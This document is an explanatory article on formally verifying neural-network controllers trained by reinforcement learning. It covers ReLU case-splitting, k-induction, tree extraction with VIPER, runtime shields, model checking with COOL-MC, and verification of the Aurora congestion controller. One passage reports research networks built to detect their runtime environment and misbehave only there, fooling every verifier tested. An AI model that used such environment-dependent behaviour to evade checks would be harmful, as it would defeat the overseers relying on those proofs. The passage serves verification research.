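# Formal verification of reinforcement-learning controllers and the search for breakpoints

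## What a verifier can say about a learned controller

Formal verification of reinforcement-learning controllers uses mathematical proof to check neural networks that have learned to control a system, for example by choosing turns for an unmanned aircraft or setting the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. The main tool is the verifier, a program that takes a network and a rule about its behaviour. It either proves that the rule holds for every input in a stated range, returns an input on which the rule fails, or runs out of time. Researchers also use verifiers to find out what a network has learned, chiefly by searching for breakpoints, the parameter values at which the verifier's result flips.

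Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, a program observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, which leads to a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to maximise the total reward over time. The result is a policy, a map from observations to actions, which in deep reinforcement learning is computed by a neural network. "Controller" here means the trained network, with its weights fixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, a survey by Landers and Doryab (2023), points out that many uses, such as air traffic control and robotics, also need assurances of safety and stability, which maximising long-run reward does not provide.

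### A brake with one input

A network small enough to check by hand shows both the problem and the method. Its input is the distance d, in metres, between a car and whatever is ahead of it. Its output is a braking force:

N(d) = ReLU(6 − d) − 2·ReLU(2 − d)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). This car starts to brake at 6 m and brakes harder as the distance shrinks, up to a force of 4 at 2 m. Below 2 m the second unit switches on and the force drops, reaching 2 at a distance of 0. Nobody would design a brake like that, but training could well produce one if the simulated car seldom came within 2 m.

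Suppose an engineer wants a force of at least 3 everywhere between 0 and 3 m, and tests the network at 1, 2 and 3 m. The forces are 3, 4 and 3, so every test passes, but the force is below 3 at every distance under 1 m. A finer grid of tests would catch this fault, but no grid can include every point in a continuous range. Grids also grow quickly with the number of inputs, and ten values for each of thirty inputs make 10³⁰ combinations. Controllers also act many times in a row, and Landers and Doryab note that when states are continuous, nobody can sample a run from every possible starting state.

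### What there is to prove

A verifier needs the rule in a fixed form. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, write it as "for every input x, P(x) implies Q(N(x))", where P picks out the inputs the rule applies to and Q describes the acceptable outputs. In the engineer's rule for the brake, P is "d lies in [0, 3]" and Q is "the force is at least 3".

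Rules about many decisions need more notation. Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be successive states. I(x₀) means that the system can start in x₀. T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) means that the controller's action in xᵢ can lead to xᵢ₊₁. One state can have many successors because the surroundings may react in several ways. A run is a sequence of states that satisfies I at its start and T at every step. Good(xᵢ) means that xᵢ, together with the controller's action in it, is acceptable.

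A safety property demands that nothing bad ever happens:

for every run: Good(x₀) and Good(x₁) and Good(x₂) and …

A liveness property allows bad moments but demands that something good happens eventually:

for every run: Good(x₀) or Good(x₁) or Good(x₂) or …

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) counts a liveness property as violated if some infinite run contains only finitely many good states.

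A robustness property concerns small disturbances of an input x̂, such as sensor noise. If the disturbance is at most ε, the output should move by at most δ:

for every x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε: |N(x) − N(x̂)| ≤ δ

The braking network is robust in this sense at every distance, with δ equal to ε, because its output never changes faster than its input. It still wrongly brakes more weakly at half a metre than at 2 m, because robustness only rules out sudden changes in output.

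### Splitting the network into linear pieces

To prove a rule, a verifier searches for an exception to it. For the brake on the range from 1 to 3 m, it looks for a d that satisfies both 1 ≤ d ≤ 3 and N(d) < 3. If no such d exists, the rule holds.

ReLU units are what makes this search hard, since everything else in the network is linear arithmetic. But each unit has only two phases. It is active when its input is positive and then copies that input, or it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. Two units give four combinations:

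| ReLU(6 − d) | ReLU(2 − d) | Distances | N(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | up to 2 m | 2 + d |
| active | inactive | 2 to 6 m | 6 − d |
| inactive | inactive | 6 m and more | 0 |
| inactive | active | none | – |

The last row is empty because no distance is both above 6 m and below 2 m.

An exception between 1 and 2 m would need 2 + d < 3, so d would have to be below 1, outside the range. An exception between 2 and 3 m would need 6 − d < 3, so d would have to be above 3, also outside the range. There is therefore no exception, which proves "d in [1, 3] implies N(d) ≥ 3" for all of the infinitely many distances in the range.

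If the range is widened to [0, 3], the same search succeeds, because the condition 2 + d < 3 now holds for all distances from 0 up to but not including 1 m. The verifier returns one of these distances as a counterexample, say d = 0, where N = 2, and the verdict is "falsified".

With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, so practical verifiers avoid splitting where they can. One way is to compute bounds first. When d is in [1, 3], 6 − d lies between 3 and 5, so the unit ReLU(6 − d) is always active and needs no split. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes this kind of deduction. Another way is to delay the splits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to treat a ReLU as a constraint of its own. The algorithm starts from values that may violate some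 of the ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only when the repairs do not produce an answer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls this delay the key idea, and adds that the worst case is still exponential.

Katz and colleagues tried the algorithm on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units. The properties they proved have the same form as the rule for the brake. One is that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

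### Soundness and completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Ordinary testing is complete if it reports success whenever it finds no counterexample, since a true property has none.

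Splitting into every possible case gives both soundness and completeness, but it is slow. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed, and the simplest of them compute with intervals. On [1, 3], the unit ReLU(6 − d) lies between 3 and 5, and ReLU(2 − d) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting twice the second from the first puts the force between 1 and 5. These bounds are correct, since the true range is 3 to 4, but they do not settle whether the force can fall below 3, so the verifier returns "unknown". The interval is too wide because the method treats the two units as independent, although both depend on d. A force of 1 would require the first unit to take its value at 3 m and the second its value at 1 m.

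Cutting the range into pieces tightens the bounds. With [1, 1.5], [1.5, 2] and [2, 3], interval arithmetic proves a force of at least 2.5. However finely the range is cut, the proven bound stays below 3, because the lower bound on the piece from 1 m to b metres is 4 − b. Newer verifiers often combine the two approaches in what Szász and colleagues describe as a branch-and-bound scheme. These verifiers divide the problem, settle the easy parts with bounds that are quick to compute, and divide the rest again until every part is settled.

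Even a sound and complete verifier proves properties of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds, so the order of its operations can change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect the hardware and software they run on and misbehave only in particular environments. These networks fooled every verifier the team tested. Because they were designed to do so, they provide little evidence of how often rounding causes ordinary controllers to fail. They do show that a property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold on the deployed machine. Rounding could break a rule that holds with no margin, such as the brake's at 1 m and at 3 m.

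### The network alone and the network in its loop

Everything proven about the brake so far concerns a single input and a single output. This is open-loop verification, which treats the network as a function and leaves out the car. Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the system it controls, where each action changes the next input.

A toy model of the road makes the difference plain. Let d be the gap to a car in front. At each decision the follower would close 3 m on its leader if it did not brake, and each unit of braking force wins back 1 m, so that

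next gap = d + N(d) − 3

Because the force is at least 3 whenever the gap is between 1 and 3 m, the gap never shrinks there, and a car that starts in that range does not crash. If the leader slows down so that the follower loses 5 m per decision instead of 3, a gap of 3 m shrinks to 1 m and then to −1 m, which is a collision. The theorem "d in [1, 3] implies N(d) ≥ 3" still holds, because it covers only the controller's output and not the motion of the cars.

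Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, observed that most work on the ACAS Xu networks had checked open-loop properties, such as that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the network advises a second later. They therefore worked backwards from collisions, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and asked whether any path from outside the system's operating range leads to one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found collisions, and the finding is stronger because a real system would have to cope with worse conditions.

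Bounds that take little compute but are loose also get looser when the controller runs in a closed loop. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that an over-estimate of the network's output becomes an over-estimate of its next input, so the error compounds. In the original toy model, with 3 m lost per decision, a gap between 1 and 3 m always leads to another gap between 1 and 3 m. Interval arithmetic puts the next gap between −1 and 5 m, so after one decision it can no longer rule out a crash, even though none ever happens. It puts the gap after that between −9 and 9 m.

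### Looking k decisions ahead

Bounded model checking is the most direct way to handle repeated decisions. The verifier makes k copies of the network, links the output of each to the input of the next through the model of the surroundings, and searches for a run that goes wrong within those k decisions. With Bad as the opposite of Good, it asks whether there are states x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ such that

I(x₀) and T(x₀, x₁) and … and T(xₖ₋₂, xₖ₋₁), and Bad(xᵢ) for at least one i

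Any solution is a real failure and includes the sequence of states that leads to it, but finding no solution shows only that nothing goes wrong within k decisions. Let the toy car start anywhere between 0.9 and 3 m. For gaps below 1 m, the shortfall from 1 m doubles at each decision, so a start at 0.9 m leads to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then −0.6 m. A search with k = 4 covers the first four of these gaps and finds no collision, while a search with k = 5 finds one. If the car started at 0.99 m instead, the crash would come three decisions later, with no sign of it in the results for smaller k. Raising k also takes more computation, because k copies of the network have k times as many ReLU units to split.

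To prove a safety property for runs of any length, verifiers can use k-induction, which has two parts. The base case is the bounded search above: no run goes wrong in its first k decisions. The inductive step takes any k good states in a row, whether or not the system could ever get there from its start, and shows that the next state is good too:

for all x₀, …, xₖ: if T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) and Good(xᵢ) hold for every i from 0 to k − 1, then Good(xₖ)

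If both parts succeed, the property holds forever, because the base case covers the first k states and the inductive step extends the guarantee one state at a time.

If the step fails, the result is inconclusive, because the sequence that breaks it may begin in a state that no real run reaches. For example, if the toy car starts between 1 and 3 m and its sensor reads gaps up to 9 m, we can try to prove that the gap is never exactly 4 m. With k = 1 the step fails, because a gap of 7 m is acceptable and leads to 4 m. The real car never has a gap of 7 m, but the step does not use the starting range. With k = 2 a counterexample would need two acceptable gaps before the 4 m, which could only be 10 m and then 7 m. Since 10 m is beyond the sensor's range, the step succeeds and the property is proven.

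Raising k does not always help. "The gap never becomes negative" is also true for this car, yet k-induction fails to prove it for any k. For k = 3, the sequence 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.6 is a counterexample to the induction step, and for a larger k, a sequence that starts closer to 1 m does the same. Proving a stronger property does work. If the gap is between 1 and 2 m, the next gap is 2d − 1, which lies between 1 and 3 m; if it is between 2 and 3 m, the next gap is exactly 3 m. So "the gap lies between 1 and 3 m" is an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true, and it rules out collisions.

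Invariants also allow an open-loop proof to establish the safety of the whole system, provided that a separate proof about the physics has established which open-loop property is needed. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer object that a closed-loop proof with a time limit is often of little use, since the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. They start from a control strategy already proven safe for unlimited time, together with its invariant. A single open-loop query then checks whether the network chooses an action that the strategy permits in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the strategy's safety guarantee also applies to the network. Finding a suitable invariant is the hard part, and Amir and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do it in general.

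For liveness, Amir and colleagues use a version of k-induction that looks for k bad states in a row, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, every stretch of k decisions contains a good state. For the toy car, k = 2 is enough to prove that the gap keeps returning to 6 m or less. The sensor reads at most 9 m, and a gap above 6 m shrinks by 3 m at the next decision, so two such gaps never occur in a row. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded model checking, which can refute a property, and k-induction, which can prove it. It raises k whenever neither succeeds, until one does or time runs out.

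### What yes or no leaves out

All these methods return a verdict without measuring how far the controller is from passing or failing. For the brake on [0, 3], "falsified" with the counterexample d = 0 does not show that the rule fails only below 1 m, or that the force never drops below 2. A network that released the brake over the entire range would get the same verdict. "Proven" on [1, 3] does not show the margin either. Here the margin is zero, so the proof would no longer hold if the required force were 3.01.

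This loss of information matters most to someone trying to improve a controller. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network that should output more than 0 for every positive input. At one stage of training, the strictest guarantee that holds is an output above −5, and later it is above −2. A verifier that checks only the original rule returns "falsified" both times.

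## Decision trees for Pong and neuron graphs: interpreting a controller before or after checking it

Verifying a controller does not make it easier to understand. Researchers who want to both verify and understand one can do either first. They can copy the network into something simpler, such as a decision tree, and verify the copy, though the proof then applies to the copy rather than the network. Or they can verify the network itself and then study how its neurons behave in the states that the check covered.

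### Copying a network into a tree

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one input with a threshold and branches left or right, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the action. Each leaf is one case for a verifier to check. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, whereas a network of 600 ReLU units can have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani note in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* that a tree usually has few enough leaves to list in advance, while a network may have too many linear pieces for that.

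Good trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves to keep a hinged pole upright. After 200,000 practice runs, the method scored 104 out of 200. Their own algorithm, VIPER, instead fits a tree to imitate a trained network.

The obvious way to imitate a network is to run it, record its action in each state, and fit a tree to the records. But the tree makes small mistakes, which lead to states that the network never visited and for which the records hold no example. An older method called DAGGER corrects this by letting the tree steer and labelling the states it reaches with the actions the network would have chosen. VIPER keeps that idea and adds a weight for each state:

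1. Run the current controller for a number of episodes and record the states. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every recorded state with the network's action and add it to a growing pool.
3. Draw a training set from the pool, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to that set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
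5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best of all the trees.

The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. V(s) is the expected total reward when the network chooses the first action too. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in s instead of the network's choice. If the ball in a game of Pong is high up and the three possible moves are worth 200, 199 and 199 points, the weight is 1. If the ball is about to land to the left of the paddle, moving left might be worth 200 points and the other moves 3, which gives a weight of 197. The second state then appears in the training set 197 times as often as the first.

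Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why agreement with the network is a poor measure of how well a copy performs. The network walks left and, one step before the end, turns off to collect a prize of T points. The right-hand end holds a prize of T − α points, with α between 0 and 1. A copy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns only α less than the network.

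"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a bound on the reward that a copy can lose. When one wrong move can forfeit all the reward, DAGGER's bound grows with the square of the episode's length, while the weighted method's bound grows in proportion to the length, provided the copy is accurate in the critical states. The theorem needs a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so it motivates VIPER but does not guarantee its performance. The experiments still support the idea. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967.

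### A proof that the paddle never misses

The clearest test of the approach is a toy version of Pong with no opponent. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle at the bottom has to keep it from falling out. The state has five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The network had 600 neurons, according to slides on the same work by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama. It averaged the maximum score of 250 time steps over 50 trial games, and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it also played perfectly.

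A game can last forever, so checking 250 steps would not be enough. The team instead set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so 40 steps are enough to cross the screen twice. The method unrolls the steps as bounded model checking does, but the proof would cover games of any length because the same argument applies again each time the ball returns to the upper half. Both the ball's motion and the tree are piecewise linear, so the claim can be written as one formula made of linear inequalities. Z3, a general-purpose solver for such formulas, searches for values that violate the claim.

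Z3 found that when the ball starts near the right-hand edge, the paddle oscillates and may miss it, a fault that had not shown up in the trial games. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Every check took just under 5 seconds.

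In a footnote, the team reports that this counterexample did not defeat the original network, so the copying had introduced the fault. They add that they cannot know whether the network fails elsewhere. The proof covers only the repaired tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree instead of the network.

On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes achieved the full score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that it keeps the pole up, but only for ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, which means that the system settles at its goal. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, because the full score required only that the pole stay above a certain height.

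The team therefore replaced the neural network teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a method from control theory that computes actions from a model of the physics, and extracted another three-node tree from that. The well-known stability proof is about this tree, which did not come from a neural network. To prove it stable, the team looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every possible motion. A solver found one in 3.9 seconds. The proof covers every start in which all four state variables are within 0.03 of the goal, under a polynomial approximation of the physics.

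Trees make verification much faster. For the 769-node Atari tree, the team computed how far an input can move before the action changes at five different states, taking under 3 seconds for each. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same for a network at four of the states, and timed out after an hour at the fifth. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap, because the network was not the one that VIPER had copied and Reluplex is an early tool.

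A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees have too many nodes for anyone to work through the calculation unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that the trees are larger than their performance requires, although much smaller than DAGGER's. The method has spread nonetheless, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several controllers acting at the same time.

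### Keeping the network behind a shield

Throwing the network away is a high price if it performs better than its copy. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, keep both. Their copy is a short program. For a pendulum that must balance upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, it is

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

The further the pendulum leans to one side and the faster it is falling, the harder the controller pushes the other way. To find the two coefficients, the algorithm changes them slightly at random, runs the program, and moves them in the direction that brings the program's actions closer to the network's. It also applies a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. When the team limited the size of the push, they could not get a safe linear program by training one directly, but they quickly got one by imitating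 a network.

The safety proof rests on a barrier, a polynomial E of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′

E starts at or below zero and never rises, so "E(s) ≤ 0" is an invariant and the system never reaches an unsafe state. If the solver finds no suitable E, the algorithm halves the region of starting states and looks for a program that works in the smaller region. It then finds further programs for the remaining starting states and combines them all into a list of if-then branches. One version of the pendulum needed three branches. The procedure may never finish, though it did on every benchmark the team tried.

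Zhu and colleagues note that this proof does not automatically apply to the network, which may act differently from the program, so they use the program as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state satisfies the invariant, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the program's action replaces it. Teuber and colleagues instead check a network in advance on every state that satisfies an invariant. The shield checks only the network's action in the current state, so it also works with networks that would fail the full check.

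The team ran each of fifteen control tasks 1,000 times, with 5,000 steps per run. In one task, a pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright. The network alone failed 60 times, and the shield prevented every failure with 65 interventions in five million steps. Across the fifteen tasks, eight of the unshielded networks failed at least once. The shield added between 2 and 10 per cent to the running time in fourteen tasks and 21 per cent in the other, an oscillator with 18 variables. These increases are rather larger than the "less than a few percent" stated in the paper's introduction. The shield intervened 93,703 times in the oscillator task, and about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary.

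The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the physics is. The shield predicts the next state with the same equations that the proof uses, so an error in them would affect both the shield and the proof.

### Copies for speed and for monitoring

Some researchers copy a neural network mainly to get a version that runs faster and uses fewer resources. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, a framework for controllers of computer networks. Metis turns systems that decide locally into decision trees. Examples are Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, and AuTO, which schedules traffic. For systems that deal with a whole network at once, Metis uses a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join many nodes, and rates the importance of each decision. The lighter versions of AuTO and Pensieve made decisions 27 times faster and used up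 to 156 times fewer resources. Any proof about the tree would apply to the deployed system, because the tree itself runs there.

Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNets*, split one large network into several very small ones. They train the large network with an extra, narrow layer just before its output. They then train a separate network, with 4 to 16 neurons, to reproduce each neuron of that layer. The final scores are weighted sums of the small networks' outputs. In mountain car, a task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, the score of the first of three actions is

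r₁ = −1.261M₂ − 1.258M₃ + 1.243M₄ − 1.206M₅ + 0.524

and the controller takes the action with the highest score. The team calls this set of equations a rule list and describes it as interpretable. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because each M is still a neural network. Someone who wants to know why M₂ is large has to study a network again, though a much smaller one.

The small size does help verification. Dey and colleagues divided the positions and speeds of the mountain car into 252 rectangles and used the tool Sherlock to bound the scores in each. In most rectangles only one action was possible. The others need further splitting, as with the intervals for the brake. This maps what the controller does, but deciding whether those actions are safe is a separate step.

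The cost in performance varies a good deal from task to task:

| Task | Measure | Network | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | points, higher is better | 21 | 21 (VIPER, 769 nodes) |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | reward, higher is better | 4,189 | 4,014 (VIPER, 9,757 nodes) |
| Lunar lander | reward, higher is better | 280 | 260 (MAGNets) |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | reward, higher is better | −61.6 | −76.8 (MAGNets) |
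| Pendulum | steps to settle, lower is better | 44.2 (with shield) | 58.6 (program alone) |
| Self-driving | steps to settle, lower is better | 145.9 (with shield) | 513.6 (program alone) |

These figures measure how well each controller does its task, not fidelity, which is how often the copy picks the same action as the network. The corridor example shows how much the two measures can differ. A copy with a perfect score may therefore explain the network poorly if it succeeds in a different way.

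Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025), in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, use a decision tree to monitor a trained controller without replacing it. Open RAN is a design for the radio part of mobile networks that lets operators combine equipment from different vendors. The operator divides radio capacity into three slices, one each for ordinary mobile broadband, large numbers of connected machines, and traffic that cannot tolerate delay. Every 250 milliseconds the controller decides how much capacity each slice gets and how the slice's users share it.

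A tree-based classifier called a slice verifier runs alongside the controller. It predicts which slice a user belongs to from the user's bit rate, the number of packets sent and the amount of data waiting. The operator already knows the correct slice, so a wrong prediction may mean that the traffic has drifted away from the training data or that the controller is misconfigured. The classifier was right 82 per cent of the time for a controller trained to maximise bit rate, and 91 per cent for one trained to keep queues short. For the first controller, almost one prediction in five was wrong in an ordinary test, so a single wrong prediction is weak evidence of a problem.

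Soundrarajan and colleagues state that the slice verifier checks for consistent behaviour "rather than formal guarantees", so despite its name it does not produce proofs. They chose it because formal methods are too slow for a controller that has to act several times a second.

### Checking the network itself

Work that starts with verification avoids the problem of the substitute. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks a trained network in its environment without copying or simplifying the network. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions and the probability of each possible next state. This model leaves the choice of action open. Once a controller makes that choice in every state, the only uncertainty left is which state comes next, and the result is a Markov chain.

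COOL-MC builds this chain from the initial state. It runs the network to get an action and adds every state that action can lead to, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear, then passes the chain to Storm, a model checker that calculates the probability of events such as "the taxi runs out of fuel". The number of neurons hardly matters, because the tool uses only the network's action in each state. However, the method depends heavily on the number of states, which must be finite. It could not list the states of toy Pong, where positions and speeds are real numbers.

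In the frozen lake task, a controller has to cross slippery ice to reach a frisbee, and each move goes as intended only a third of the time. Storm calculated a 0.18 probability that the trained network falls into the water. The calculation also showed that the network always reaches one particular square, and that a successful step down from there makes the rest of the trip safe. If it slips sideways into the neighbouring square, its chance of reaching the frisbee drops to 0.76.

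Holding the controller fixed also shrinks the problem. In a taxi task with 8,576 states, the chain had only 252, and Storm confirmed that the taxi always completes two jobs and never runs out of fuel. In a task where the controller must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had 119 million transitions and Storm ran out of memory, but it could handle the chain, which had 29 million. On a 12 × 12 grid the chain had 89 million transitions, and the check failed on the team's laptop, which had 8 gigabytes of memory.

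The tool can also test what happens when a sensor is coarse. If a fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, COOL-MC allows every action that the network would choose at any of those levels. Storm then calculates the highest and lowest probabilities of success under this uncertainty.

A check of this kind can also produce an explanation. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes a controller that recommends treatment in a model of intensive care. The method removes one input feature at a time from the network and reruns the model checker. Removing one feature lowered the probability of survival more than removing any other. A separate measure, which shuffles a feature's values to test how much the decisions depend on it, ranked the same feature first in 93.4 per cent of states.

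### Which neurons fire together

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, examine the controller's neural network after checking it. They use COOL-MC to collect the reachable states relevant to a given property. They then run the network on those states, record each neuron's activity, and build a graph with neurons as nodes. The weight of the connection between two neurons is the correlation of their activity over those states.

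The braking network shows how the graph's weights depend on that choice. At distances of 0, 1 and 2 m, its first unit outputs 6, 5 and 4 and its second outputs 2, 1 and 0. Both outputs fall by 1 with each metre, so their correlation is 1. At 1, 2 and 3 m, the first unit outputs 5, 4 and 3 and the second outputs 1, 0 and 0, and the correlation drops to 0.87. The same network therefore produces two different graphs. Gross and Spieker use such differences to compare how a network works in different situations.

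They apply two measures to each graph. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives a neuron a high score if it has strong connections to other neurons with high scores:

PR(i) = (1 − c)/n + c · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · PR(j)/Dⱼ

Here n is the number of neurons, wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, Dⱼ is the sum of neuron j's weights, and c is usually 0.85. The other measure comes from the Louvain algorithm, which groups the neurons into communities with strong internal connections. Its modularity score, between −1 and 1, compares the weight inside the communities with the weight expected by chance.

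In the main experiment, which uses the taxi, Gross and Spieker compared the 12 states linked to completing one job with the 206 linked to completing two. The top-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two. The communities overlapped by about 97 per cent, which suggests that largely the same parts of the network handle both. They also split the 206 states by how much the choice of action matters, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. In the 22 critical states, the leading inputs were the passenger's destination and whether the passenger was on board. In the other 184, they were the destination and the taxi's x-coordinate.

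The results were less distinctive for a cleaning robot whose controller had four hidden layers of 512 neurons. The graphs for two different properties ranked the inputs identically, and their communities overlapped by 95 per cent.

To test the rankings, Gross and Spieker cut the connections from the top-ranked inputs and ran the model checker again. When the taxi had two jobs to complete, these inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Without them, the probability of finishing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, the same as if the taxi picked one of the four possible destinations at random. With one job, cutting the top-ranked inputs reduced the probability of finishing it to 0.

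This is good evidence that the network needs those inputs, but weaker evidence for the graph. Gross and Spieker report no matching test of cutting low-ranked inputs, which might have done just as much damage. Twelve states are also very few for estimating correlations among so many neurons, so some strong correlations will arise by chance. One of the leading inputs for the first job was the x-coordinate of the destination, although the first passenger always has the same destination. Cutting an input that hardly varies can ruin a controller by removing a constant that later layers rely on, even if the network does not use that input to tell states apart.

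Such a graph also could not settle a safety query by itself. Suppose we add 1 to the braking network's output force at every distance. The new network brakes with a force of at least 3 everywhere between 0 and 3 m, so it satisfies the rule that the original violates. But adding a constant to a neuron's output does not change its correlation with anything, so the safe and unsafe networks have the same graph on any set of distances.

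Gross and Spieker get all their safety results from Storm, both before and after cutting the connections. The graph suggests which inputs or neurons to cut next, but a further check has to confirm the suggestion. An explanation built from breakpoints needs no such confirmation because it consists of the verifier's results.

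## Internet congestion control: yes-or-no answers about Aurora

Aurora is a neural network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Before anyone searched for breakpoints in it, researchers had used verifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about it. The answers did not always agree, and at least one reported proof appears to have been wrong.

### What Aurora observes

Many senders share the internet's links, and together they often try to send more data than the links can carry. Sending too fast makes queues build up along the route, so packets arrive late or not at all, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Congestion control means finding a good sending rate without knowing how much capacity is free. Nathan Jay and four colleagues introduced Aurora for this task in 2019.

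After each change of rate, Aurora measures three things:

- latency inflation, which is how quickly the delay is rising or falling
- latency ratio, the average delay divided by the shortest delay so far, which is never below 1
- send ratio, the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive, which is 1 if they all arrive and 2 if half of them are lost

The network receives these measurements for the last ten changes, thirty numbers in all, and returns a single number. The sender speeds up if that number is positive, slows down if it is negative, and keeps the same rate if it is zero.

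Aurora is a tiny network, with 48 neurons according to Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. Amir and colleagues describe these neurons as a single hidden layer. Each ACAS Xu network has 300. Most of the other learned controllers for computer systems that Eliyahu and colleagues list are also small, with between 20 and about 1,500 neurons. They suggest that this is because engineers choose a few meaningful inputs by hand, whereas an image classifier has to find useful features in raw pixels.

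Aurora's neurons originally used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that is not made of linear pieces. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network, which then earned similar rewards. Their results apply to this retrained version, and they warn that the results depend heavily on the training data and the length of training.

### From Verily to whiRL 2.0

Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) introduced Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. To the best of their knowledge, it was the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Verily turns a question about several decisions into a single query and passes it to Marabou, an existing verifier for neural networks.

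The team tried Verily on Custard, a congestion controller that Aurora's designers had published in 2018. They asked whether Custard could get stuck at a rate far below capacity when no other traffic shared its link. In a stuck state, the rate has been constant, every packet has arrived, the delay has not changed, and the network's output leaves the rate as it is. The network's next input is then identical, so its output stays the same forever. Verily found no such state, and each query took about a minute.

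That result covers an endless run, but the verifier only had to examine one decision because the state repeats immediately. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that all of Verily's published checks were of this kind. Their tool, whiRL, uses bounded model checking to search longer sequences. Amir and colleagues then added k-induction in whiRL 2.0 so that the tool could also prove properties for runs of any length. They also added a search for the limits within which a property holds and an option to ignore chosen inputs.

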